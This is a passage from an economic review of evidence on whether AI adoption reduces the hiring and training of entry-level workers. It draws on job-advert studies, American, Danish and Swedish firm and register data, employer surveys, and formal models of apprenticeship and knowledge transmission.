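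This figure is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots. The IMF published it in January 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT's release, so a five-year effect can only come from places where employers wanted AI skills before that release. AI skills may also not have caused the whole decline. In occupations with little exposure to AI, employment was about 4% to 5% lower one year and three years after AI skills appeared. The IMF's economists suggest that losses in other occupations had spread to these, but the areas may have been losing jobs for unrelated reasons.

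### Building AI and using it

Jaumotte and colleagues also separated the skills needed to build AI systems from those needed to use them. Of the American adverts in 2024 that asked for AI skills, about half asked only for skills in using it, a quarter only for skills in building it, and a quarter for both. In the United States, adverts asking for building skills offered over 8% more pay, but those asking for skills in using AI offered only about 2% more, slightly less than the premium for new skills unrelated to AI. In the United Kingdom, adverts asking for either kind offered 7.5% to 8% more.

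People with backgrounds in computing, science, engineering or mathematics held nearly 60% of the AI-building skills listed in nearly 18 million American online profiles. Skills in using AI were spread much more evenly across fields of study. The AI skills that are easiest for outsiders to acquire therefore carry the smallest pay premium in the American market. Among people who listed any new skill, 85% had at least a bachelor's degree, against 60% of those who listed only older skills. Because online profiles overrepresent professionals, the gap between these two figures is more informative than either one alone.

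Galeano, Hodge and Ruder of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta studied the same question from the employers' side in *By Degree(s)* (2025). They searched 427.6 million American job adverts from 2010 to 2024 for 349 AI skills and grouped the adverts by the lowest qualification the employer would accept.

| Minimum education in the advert | Share of adverts asking for an AI skill, 2024 |
|---|---|
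| High school diploma or equivalent | 0.5% |
| Associate degree (usually two years) | 1.4% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.7% |
| Master's degree | 5.0% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 5.3% |

Only 9% of private-sector adverts for AI jobs were open to people without a bachelor's degree, compared with nearly 19% in the public sector. Among jobs open to people without one, growth came mostly from computer occupations. The share for associate-degree jobs rose in a single year from only 0.8% to 1.4%.

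More recent data come from *Degree Requirements are Dropping*, in which Hatton and Milde of Lightcast compare 2019 with later years. In American occupations that traditionally require a degree, the share of job adverts requiring one has fallen by roughly 14%. But in nearly every field, employers are more likely to require a degree when they also ask for AI skills. One possible reason is that AI skills are often added to a profession, such as medicine or finance, that already requires a degree.

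In computing, by contrast, employers have become less likely since 2019 to require a degree for AI jobs, including AI engineering, and more likely to require one for other jobs. They still require degrees more often for AI jobs than for other computing jobs, but the gap is narrowing. This is the best evidence in these data that employers will accept proof of ability instead of a degree in a field too new for most degree courses to have covered. This change mainly helps people who have taught themselves to build AI systems, and is less relevant to graduates in other subjects who use them.

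Adverts for junior jobs increasingly mention AI too. According to a 2026 survey update by NACE, the American National Association of Colleges and Employers, demand for AI skills in entry-level jobs has nearly tripled since the autumn of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that PwC, a consultancy, analysed more than a billion adverts and found employers asking for more senior skills in entry-level jobs that are highly exposed to AI. The job-search company FrogHire.ai, in its *2026 AI Readiness Report* (2026), counted 2.62 million American adverts mentioning AI between January 2025 and March 2026, of which 233,035 (about 9%) were entry-level. Counting adverts that mention AI is a much looser measure than counting those that require AI skills.

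Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found a similar pattern among large American companies. They estimated each company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, from how its share price moved with total use of agents. In the six months after a major upgrade to Anthropic's Claude Code in September 2025, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.87% lower growth in adverts for jobs requiring less than six years' experience. There was no clear effect on adverts for senior jobs. Adverts that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed, while growth in the others was 5.23% lower. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, but the result suggests that the openings least affected were for people with experience or AI skills.

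### AI governance and privacy work

A graduate in law, politics or philosophy might hope to start in AI governance, the work of setting and enforcing rules for an organisation's AI systems. Privacy work is the best-measured part of this field. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 1,143 American privacy job adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025. Of these, 51% mentioned AI and 73% mentioned a degree requirement. On experience, 35% asked for four to six years, 29% for one to three, and 18% gave no figure.

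Nearly half of the adverts were formally open to someone with three years' experience or less. But few of the posts look like first jobs. Only 18 adverts were for privacy coordinators, associates or fellows, while 59 were for privacy counsel, who are lawyers. Of the adverts that gave a salary, half offered more than $135,425.

The adverts also suggest that this new work might not create many new openings, because employers often add AI duties to existing posts. A "Global Privacy Counsel", for example, becomes a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". In an industry survey that Yener and colleagues cite, 69% of chief privacy officers said they had some responsibility for overseeing AI. When current staff take on the new work, people already in the profession get it without competing against outsiders. Because the researchers searched only for privacy titles, they could have missed separate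 AI governance jobs that are easier for beginners to get.

Employers also don't seem to accept interpersonal skills in place of technical ones. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, found that employers asked for collaboration in 88.6% of 500 adverts for machine-learning jobs and communication in 72.2%. The figures for ordinary software jobs were statistically indistinguishable.

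### Which firms want new skills

People often describe companies founded around AI as small teams of experienced engineers, which would make them a poor place to start a career, but there is little solid data on whether this is true. The IMF study matched job adverts to American companies' accounts and found that demand for new skills grew most at firms that were younger, more innovative and more productive. These firms were also larger, but that is weak evidence against the description of small teams, because the accounts cover companies listed on a stock exchange and so leave out almost all start-ups.

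The IMF's economists found one way firms get expertise without recruiting beginners, the "acquire-hire", in which a company buys another mainly for its staff. They cite press reports that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 partly to compete for AI talent. After such deals, buyers tend to recruit fewer people with new skills from outside.

### Adverts and actual hires

Nearly all of this evidence about AI roles comes from job adverts. Yener and colleagues point out that an advert may describe an ideal candidate who is hard to find, and that employers may revise their expectations while recruiting. If employers routinely relax requirements such as a degree and five years' experience, the adverts make AI work look harder to get into than it is. Online adverts also overrepresent highly skilled jobs.

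Employers are more likely to hire beginners when applicants are scarce, and at present they are not. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, when adverts for entry-level jobs were down 7.5% from a year earlier and those for senior jobs were up 14.7%. People with ten or more years' experience made up 30% of applicants to entry-level jobs, and 76% had at least three years. Employers with such experienced applicants have little reason to hire a beginner. Zillman (2026) reports in *How AI and ‘experience creep’ are making it harder for new graduates* that companies now want a fuller résumé for entry-level jobs as technology openings become scarcer.

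The available evidence on hires is more encouraging for young people, at least those who can program. LinkedIn used members' profiles to see which jobs entry-level workers had moved into over three years, and "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing title, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. As with LinkedIn's job counts, the growth may be from a small base, and it isn't evidence that people without technical training are getting such jobs. But employers do give some of these jobs to people at the start of their careers, as the Census data on earlier new work would suggest.

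To settle the matter, researchers would need to match adverts for AI roles with the people who got them, recording each person's education, previous job and years of work. If many hires fell short of the stated requirements, the objection to using adverts would be right. Researchers would also need to know whether those hires came from unrelated occupations or had moved over from software and consulting. The Census Bureau's survey answers contain some of this information, but the Bureau last updated its index of job titles in 2018, so the index doesn't yet include titles that have appeared since ChatGPT's release. As a result, the method that showed who got earlier new work can't yet be used for the new work around AI.

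## Do firms and countries that use more AI hire fewer beginners?

Most of the evidence so far comes from ranking occupations by what AI could do in them. A more direct test is to compare the hiring of beginners at employers that use AI with that at other employers. Economists in the United States and Denmark have done this, and their estimates range from no effect to a fall of about a tenth. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to see from outside which firms use AI, and the economists decide this in different ways.

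### American firms that advertise for people to install AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their model of junior work on about 281,000 American firms. In the May 2026 version of their paper on seniority, they combined job adverts with the online résumés of about 65 million people who worked at these firms between 2015 and 2025. They count the two lowest of Revelio Labs' seniority grades as junior and the rest, from associate up, as senior.

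Hosseini and Lichtinger inferred each firm's use of AI from its job adverts. Of nearly 200 million adverts posted since 2021, 603,152 contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". They used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought a "GenAI integrator", someone who would bring generative AI into the firm's operations. Any firm that posted at least one of these by March 2025 counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters are 3.7% of the firms but have about 16% of the employees. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how employees describe their own jobs online. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

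From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It began to fall behind at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment grew faster at adopters from 2015 onward, and that trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter also gives a gap of about 9%.

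The loss was larger in jobs that AI can do. At firms that adopted AI, juniors' employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 log points relative to the least exposed ones, while seniors' kept rising. Losses were larger for juniors from middle-ranking universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

Most of the decline came from hiring. After 2022, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. The paper describes this as a cut in hiring of about 80%, but that figure comes from dividing 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average number of junior hires across all firms in the sample. Adopters are much larger than the average firm and hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the cut is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the employment data better.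 A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or about 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at a typical adopter.

### Did firms cut hiring before they used AI?

Junior hiring at adopting firms began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, as in the Census records. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advert, compared with about 400 a month from late 2023 to the end of 2024. So most adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to install AI when their junior hiring began to fall.

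Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. A firm that thinks it will need fewer junior analysts in two years can avoid dismissing people later by leaving posts empty now. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and several large companies publicly linked changes in hiring to AI that year. IBM, for example, planned to replace 7,800 jobs. The data don't record managers' expectations, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, and firms expected too much too soon, some of the lost junior hiring could return.

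Another of the paper's tests lines firms up by the date of their first integrator advert instead of by calendar date. Junior employment at adopters showed no significant difference from other firms over the eight quarters before the advert. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight. This is good evidence that the decline is connected with adoption and not just with the year 2023, but it fits poorly with the idea that firms cut back in anticipation of AI. A firm that in early 2023 expected AI to replace juniors, but first advertised in late 2024, should have been shrinking its junior staff before the advert. Because the data end in early 2025, the eight-quarter figure comes only from firms that had advertised by early 2023, a small minority of adopters.

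In contrast, Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, hired more entry-level software engineers. Giving existing programmers an AI assistant may well affect juniors differently than rebuilding the firm's work around AI.

### Two Danish studies with different answers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about AI instead of inferring its use from adverts. With the national statistics office, they surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported whether their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. The researchers then linked the answers to official records, up to December 2024, of everyone employed at those workplaces,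 including people who had since left.

Employment of young people fell in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, even where employers also provided their own chatbot and training. Hires and departures did not change either. The estimates rule out a change of more than 2% in total hours, or of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career staff.

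Junior workers' share of employment at Danish firms is about 8%. If these firms had reacted as strongly as Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters, with a 9% fall in junior employment and little change for everyone else, the share would have dropped by about 0.7 points. That is about twice the largest drop consistent with the Danish estimates, 0.33 points. Because about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that adoption could have lowered the national share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The national share actually fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024.

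They found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots, but those people were more likely to have changed occupation. Between the period before ChatGPT and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours did. People most often moved into IT support and office support, which don't require formal credentials, and the earnings of everyone who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is some of the best evidence that AI helps people enter new work, although newcomers to an occupation may simply find chatbots more useful. The survey also went only to people who already had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so it could not reach anyone who had tried to enter one and failed.

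Economists at Denmark's central bank got a different answer in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). They used the official survey of firms' technology, which has included questions about AI every year since 2022, to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, measured how far its employment later departed from that trend, and compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported not using AI.

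Employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Hiring fell and departures did not rise, so the number of workers with less than two years at the firm dropped 28 log points below trend. In occupations exposed to AI, adopters' employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not respond. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), an earlier presentation of this research, found that the decline was concentrated among workers under 30 and the highly educated.

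The calculation assumes that adopters would have kept growing as they did in 2021 and 2022, when economies were recovering from the pandemic. If those firms had grown unusually fast and then slowed to a normal rate, they would fall further below the old trend every month. The gap did widen in roughly a straight line, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits the pattern across occupations less well, unless jobs exposed to AI had also grown fastest during the recovery.

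Timing may explain some of the difference between the two Danish studies. The central bank's economists followed firms that had used AI since 2023, whereas many of the workplaces that encourage chatbots in Humlum and Vestergaard's study may have started only shortly before the survey. If firms adjust slowly, the second group would show a smaller gap. But the central bank's gap had already reached 6% after two years, well outside the 2% limit, so timing can't explain all of the difference. The studies also differ in whom they asked. A firm whose manager reports using AI may have reorganised work around it, while a workplace that only encourages chatbots may have changed very little.

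### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

All three studies compare firms that chose to use AI with firms that didn't, and the two groups differed to begin with. The table shows averages for Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of employees | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors who work in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
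| Firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |
| Firms based in California | 20% | 14% |

Adopters are unusually common in the industries that hired heavily in 2021. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for this by comparing firms with others in the same broad industry, separately for juniors and seniors. They also found that adopters' junior employment did not fall more than other firms' in response to unexpected changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. Rates rose much less in those years than in 2022 and 2023, so this check is only partly reassuring.

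*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure are more likely to adopt AI and related technologies. Bonin and her co-authors found that adopters were larger and had more educated staff, so they compared each firm with its own past.

None of these methods accounts for firms that adopt AI because they already plan to hire fewer people. Bonin and her colleagues accept that a firm's AI use and its employment probably both result from a wider strategy, and they don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

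Unreported use creates a different problem, because it puts AI users in the comparison group. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor offered tools or training had used chatbots for their jobs, though only 7% did so every day. The problem is probably larger in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. Only 3.7% of their firms count as adopters, but in the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a quarter of service firms in the New York region reported using AI in 2024.

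Suppose AI reduces junior employment by 10% at any firm whose staff use it. If staff use it at every adopter and at 40% of other firms, junior employment falls by 10% among adopters and by an average of 4% among the others, so the comparison shows an effect of about 6% instead of 10%. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore consider their estimate conservative. They also note that informal use may affect employment differently from a deliberate project. If an employer doesn't know that its staff use chatbots, it has no reason to hire fewer people, and the comparison is hardly distorted.

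Workers moving between firms can push the estimate in the opposite direction. If adopters turn away 100 graduates and other firms hire them, the gap between the two groups grows by 200 even though all 100 graduates have jobs. The Danish central bank found no clear effect on total employment. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, took this to mean that people who might have joined adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere. A 9% fall at American adopters therefore doesn't show that junior jobs fell by 9% overall.

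### What employers report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

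In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, 61% of service firms used AI, although at the typical one only 17% of staff did. Among service firms that used AI, 4% had laid people off because of it in the past six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and about 13% had hired more. The Census Bureau's much larger national survey shows a similar balance. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of businesses answering in the winter of 2025–26 said AI had raised their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference.

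These answers are good evidence against large job losses, but they give little information about beginners. A manager with 200 staff who decides not to replace two trainees can fairly report that AI has not changed employment. A small cut in total employment can also be a large cut for juniors. If the 0.7% cut that executives expect fell entirely on early-career staff, and they made up 8% of the workforce as in the Danish data, almost 9% of their jobs would go. The New York Fed's survey counts firms, not jobs, so the 13% that hired more and the 15% that hired fewer may not cancel out. The firms hiring more may also be recruiting experienced people rather than beginners.

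In Denmark, small firms account for the whole decline, but in the United States the signs point the other way. *AI Adoption and Employment Expectations* (Aarons and Sarkar, New York Fed, 2026) examined a 2025 survey of small businesses and found that AI users were more likely than non-users to expect to add staff over the following year, even after allowing for differences between the firms and their owners. *Small Businesses Using AI Are Hiring More, Not Less* (International Business Times, 2026) describes research in which very small adopters increased their headcount faster than comparable firms. However, owners who plan to expand may be more likely to try AI, and neither finding covers the age or experience of the people hired.

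### Sweden and its neighbours

Evidence from other countries mostly concerns exposure to AI, not recorded use, but it comes from national registers that cover nearly every worker, which the United States lacks. The most detailed evidence is from Sweden, where Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used the monthly returns that employers file with the tax authority listing everyone on their payroll. They compared occupations within the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not affect the result. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of people aged 31 to 49 was essentially unaffected.

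Lodefalk and his colleagues also checked whether interest rates could explain the fall in job adverts. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Adverts fell from that month at every level of exposure to AI, with a relative drop of about 12% in highly exposed occupations. The estimate of any further drop after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They conclude that monetary policy explains the general fall in vacancies, and that AI has changed whom employers hire.

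Swedish employment law complicates that conclusion. Under its last-in, first-out rule, employers that cut jobs must generally dismiss their newest staff first. If firms had shrunk exposed teams through layoffs for any reason, young workers would have lost out most. This doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the fall in hires. But the rule may also reduce hiring when firms want smaller teams, because an employer that can't choose whom to dismiss has a strong reason not to recruit. In Sweden, we would therefore expect a gap between young and old from anything that made employers want fewer people in exposed jobs, and AI is only one candidate.

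Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen applied a similar method to data on Finland's whole population and found no decline comparable to Sweden's. Lodefalk and his colleagues then reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and switched to the Finnish team's preferred measure of exposure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish firms may use AI less intensively, or that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed first jobs, but they have no conclusive evidence for either explanation.

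Results elsewhere are closer to Sweden's. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Germany, reports that employment of people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations while total employment is stable. Meng and Chen report that Palladino and colleagues found employers in France hiring fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed jobs, but also ending fewer of those contracts. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research on the United Kingdom by Klein Teeselink and colleagues as further evidence linking AI to falling junior employment.

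The countries using the most AI have not necessarily lost the most junior jobs. Denmark has the highest rate of business AI use in the European Union, at 41% of firms, about double the average. Yet Bonin and her colleagues found no clear divergence between young Danes and other workers in overall employment or wages. Employment of young people can fall in exposed occupations while they find work in others, particularly when, as in Denmark, most firms are not shrinking.

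Comparing American states avoids some of these difficulties, since they share a central bank and have mostly similar employment law. In ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell most in the states where people use Claude most. This is the clearest link between how much AI people in a place use and how many beginners are hired there. But states with many technology companies may both use Claude heavily and have had a large correction after the hiring boom.

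### What would settle the question

Comparing AI users with non-users is becoming less informative every year. Bonin and her colleagues chose firms that adopted AI in 2023 partly because it had become so widespread by 2025 that the remaining non-users no longer made a credible comparison group. Future studies will need to measure how much each firm uses AI each month, and for which tasks. AI companies and software suppliers hold such records. Researchers could link these records to Danish or Swedish registers to see whether a firm's junior hiring falls after its AI use rises. The records would also capture staff who use chatbots without being asked to.

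To test whether firms hire fewer beginners because of what they expect AI to do, researchers would need to ask managers about their expectations before those managers decide which posts to fill, then track who is hired. If expectations caused the fall, hiring should have dropped most at firms that expected the most from AI, even where staff barely used it. Hiring should also recover at firms where AI did less than managers expected.

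Researchers could also use the registers to follow graduates of courses that used to supply the adopting firms and see where they went instead, which is the question that matters most to beginners. If most found similar work at other employers within a year, the fall in junior hiring at adopters would matter much less than if they ended up in jobs that didn't use their training.

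## Will employers keep training beginners?

If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people, because senior staff start out as juniors. A few years of weak hiring could therefore have effects long after hiring recovers. Whether firms keep hiring beginners depends on what they gain from people who usually cost more than they produce at first.

### What a junior is worth to a firm

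A firm accepts the early loss because it expects to have a skilled worker later. Lambert and Schindler express this as a formula for the value of a junior to the firm. The numerator is what she produces in a year, minus her wage, plus the chance of her promotion that year multiplied by the value of a senior. The denominator is the sum of three yearly rates: the discount rate (how much less the firm values money that arrives a year later), the promotion rate and the quit rate.

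value of a junior = (current output − wage + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + promotion rate + quit rate)

Current output here means what the junior adds after subtracting the senior time that supervising her takes up.

Suppose, with invented figures in thousands of dollars, that a junior produces 50 a year and earns 60. Each year, one junior in four is promoted and one in five leaves. A senior is worth 100 to the firm, and the discount rate is 5%. The junior is then worth (50 − 60 + 0.25 × 100) ÷ (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 30, even though the firm loses 10 a year on her while she is a junior. If AI takes over some beginner tasks and her output falls to 35, her value falls to zero, and the firm has no reason to pay to recruit her.

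Lambert and Schindler built the formula to study remote work, which they assume makes juniors more costly to supervise and slower to earn promotion. AI can also change supervision costs and the time to promotion, so the formula is useful for studying its effects.

| Change | Calculation | Value of a junior |
|---|---|---|
| None | (50 − 60 + 0.25 × 100) ÷ 0.50 | 30 |
| AI takes over beginner tasks | (35 − 60 + 0.25 × 100) ÷ 0.50 | 0 |
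| AI takes over beginner tasks and makes a senior worth 160 | (35 − 60 + 0.25 × 160) ÷ 0.50 | 30 |
| Remote work slows promotion, without AI | (50 − 60 + 0.15 × 100) ÷ 0.40 | 12.5 |

The third row shows that a firm may still want juniors who produce less if AI makes seniors valuable enough. However, the firm gains only the part of a senior's extra output that it doesn't pay out in wages. It could also restore the junior's value to 30 by cutting her wage from 60 to 45. But in ADP's payroll records, starting pay has no clear relation to AI exposure, so firms seem to have adjusted hiring instead.

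In the example, the promotion rate stays at 0.25 when AI takes over beginner tasks. But if juniors learn their trade by doing those tasks, they would also become ready for promotion more slowly, or not at all. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) start from the argument that automating junior tasks may disrupt how workers build skill and so affect the economy's long-run output.

### Paying for training with routine work

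Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the bargain between a trainee and an expert. The trainee can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so in exchange she does menial work for less than it is worth. Once AI does that work almost for free, she has little to offer in return. But AI may also raise what a fully trained person can produce, which gives the expert more to teach and the trainee more to work towards. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes these two effects as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

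Garicano and Rayo use an "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.718, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

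A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose the trainee earns nothing for T years and then keeps everything she produces, which is X a year. She can leave at any time and live on what she can produce by then. If the discount rate is r and she has s years of training left, she will stay only if her current output is no more than X × e^(−rs), because otherwise leaving would pay better. The expert therefore releases knowledge gradually and keeps the trainee's output in the meantime. Discounted to the start of training, that output is worth

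T × X × e^(−rT)

The expert's profit from training is largest when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the discount rate (10% in the table). The trainee then starts with an output of X ÷ e, or about 37% of a full expert's output, X. If AI can't match that starting level, it doesn't affect the bargain. If it can, the expert has to teach the trainee more at the outset, and training lasts only ln(X ÷ AI's output) ÷ r years.

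| Expertise leverage ratio | Years of training | Expert's gain, in years of a full expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The gain hardly changes just below e, but it shrinks quickly as the ratio approaches 1. An expert can still do better than before with a ratio below e if AI raises X enough. For example, with a ratio of 2 and a 50% rise in X, the gain would be 5.2 years of the old output. Meeting the threshold therefore guarantees that a profession is safe, but falling below it does not necessarily doom one.

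According to Kellogg Insight, a firm would need to compare what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone to find out where a profession stands. Every improvement in AI changes both amounts. Where AI already does most of an expert's work, the ratio of the first to the second could be close to 1 even if the expert has become much more productive.

### Who learns from whom

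Training could also get worse even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Experts differ in skill. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert, because tacit knowledge passes only between people who work together. Novices have no savings, cannot borrow against future earnings, and cannot accept a wage below zero.

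The economy grows in this model because the best experts each train several novices, while the weakest experts train none and their knowledge is lost. If each expert needs n novices, long-run output grows by a factor of n^θ per period. A period is one stage of life, and θ measures how far the very best experts stand above the rest.

Automation lets each expert work with fewer novices. Output rises at once, partly because machines do the automated tasks better and partly because the novices whom top experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now start producing. Everyone still has a job, but those novices learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves, so growth slows permanently.

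In Ide's numerical illustration, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices at the newly automated tasks. Growth per period falls from about 30% to about 10%. Compared with an economy that never automated these tasks, output would be as follows.

| Periods after automation | Output relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
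| 3 | 1.00 (just below) |
| 4 | 0.84 |

Ide chose these figures to show the mechanism, not to make a forecast. The result reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and train more novices in total, or if technology creates enough new tasks for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but says there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates now take jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

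The most doubtful assumption in Ide's model is that novices learn tacit knowledge only from the expert they work for. Ide cites good evidence that such contact matters. Emanuel and her colleagues found that young engineers sitting near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But in the customer support experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI tool spread the habits of the best agents to weaker ones, who kept some of the benefit when the tool failed. If AI can do the same for more complex work, a junior with a mediocre mentor would lose less than the model implies.

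### Which junior work managers would give to AI

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany tested how much the type of work matters to people who make hiring decisions. In the summer of 2026, they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in work that beginners typically do. For a random half, this was standardised work such as data maintenance and simple research. For the others, it was work that required judgement, such as interpreting information and preparing individual recommendations.

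The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The average was 3.2 for standardised work and 0.54 points lower for complex work, at about 2.7, which is still only a little below the middle of the scale. Managers also wanted people to check AI's output, rating its importance at an average of 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work.

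Before reading the scenario, managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

On balance, managers expected to hire fewer experienced people, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Expected cuts were most common at large firms, where 43% of those in the information economy expected less entry-level hiring. They were also more common at firms with falling revenue, so some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

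The scenario was hypothetical, and managers did not have to consider wages, applicants or the cost of installing AI. Rost and Stephany also waited until after the scenario to ask how important beginners are for developing future skilled staff, because they worried that asking earlier would make managers think about the long term and change their answers. The 0.54 points therefore reflect decisions made without a prompt to consider training, and a firm that plans its workforce years ahead might decide differently.

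Managers are more willing to give AI standardised work than complex work, so complex work is safer for beginners. But this result doesn't show how beginners would become good at complex work, and in many professions people develop judgement by doing standardised work first.

### What employers have done

AI tools have spread fastest in software development, so changes in junior hiring should appear there early. Westby, Modestino and Cheng found fewer adverts for junior developers after ChatGPT's release. The fall relative to senior adverts was concentrated at larger firms and in larger labour markets. In the remaining junior adverts, employers put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI-specific skills.

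Employers who ask for more experience in a junior post are asking for someone whom another employer has already begun to train. But employers also raise their requirements in weak labour markets, when they can be choosy. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research which found that requirements can fall again when applicants become scarce, so the higher requirements could be temporary.

A study of actual hires found something different. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. All of the firms already stored their code on GitHub, which is owned by Dillon's employer, Microsoft. GitHub launched the company version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in January 2023. Large firms find it much easier to buy a new tool during a scheduled contract review, when their lawyers, security staff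 and buyers are already meeting. The firms had set their review schedules before Copilot existed, so an early review encouraged some of them to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

A year after the review, these firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% among firms that adopted because of the review, from about 55 people to 39. Departures did not rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers held steady. They also estimate that adoption cut the share of junior technical hires going into roles that consisted largely of coding from 72% before Copilot to 52%.

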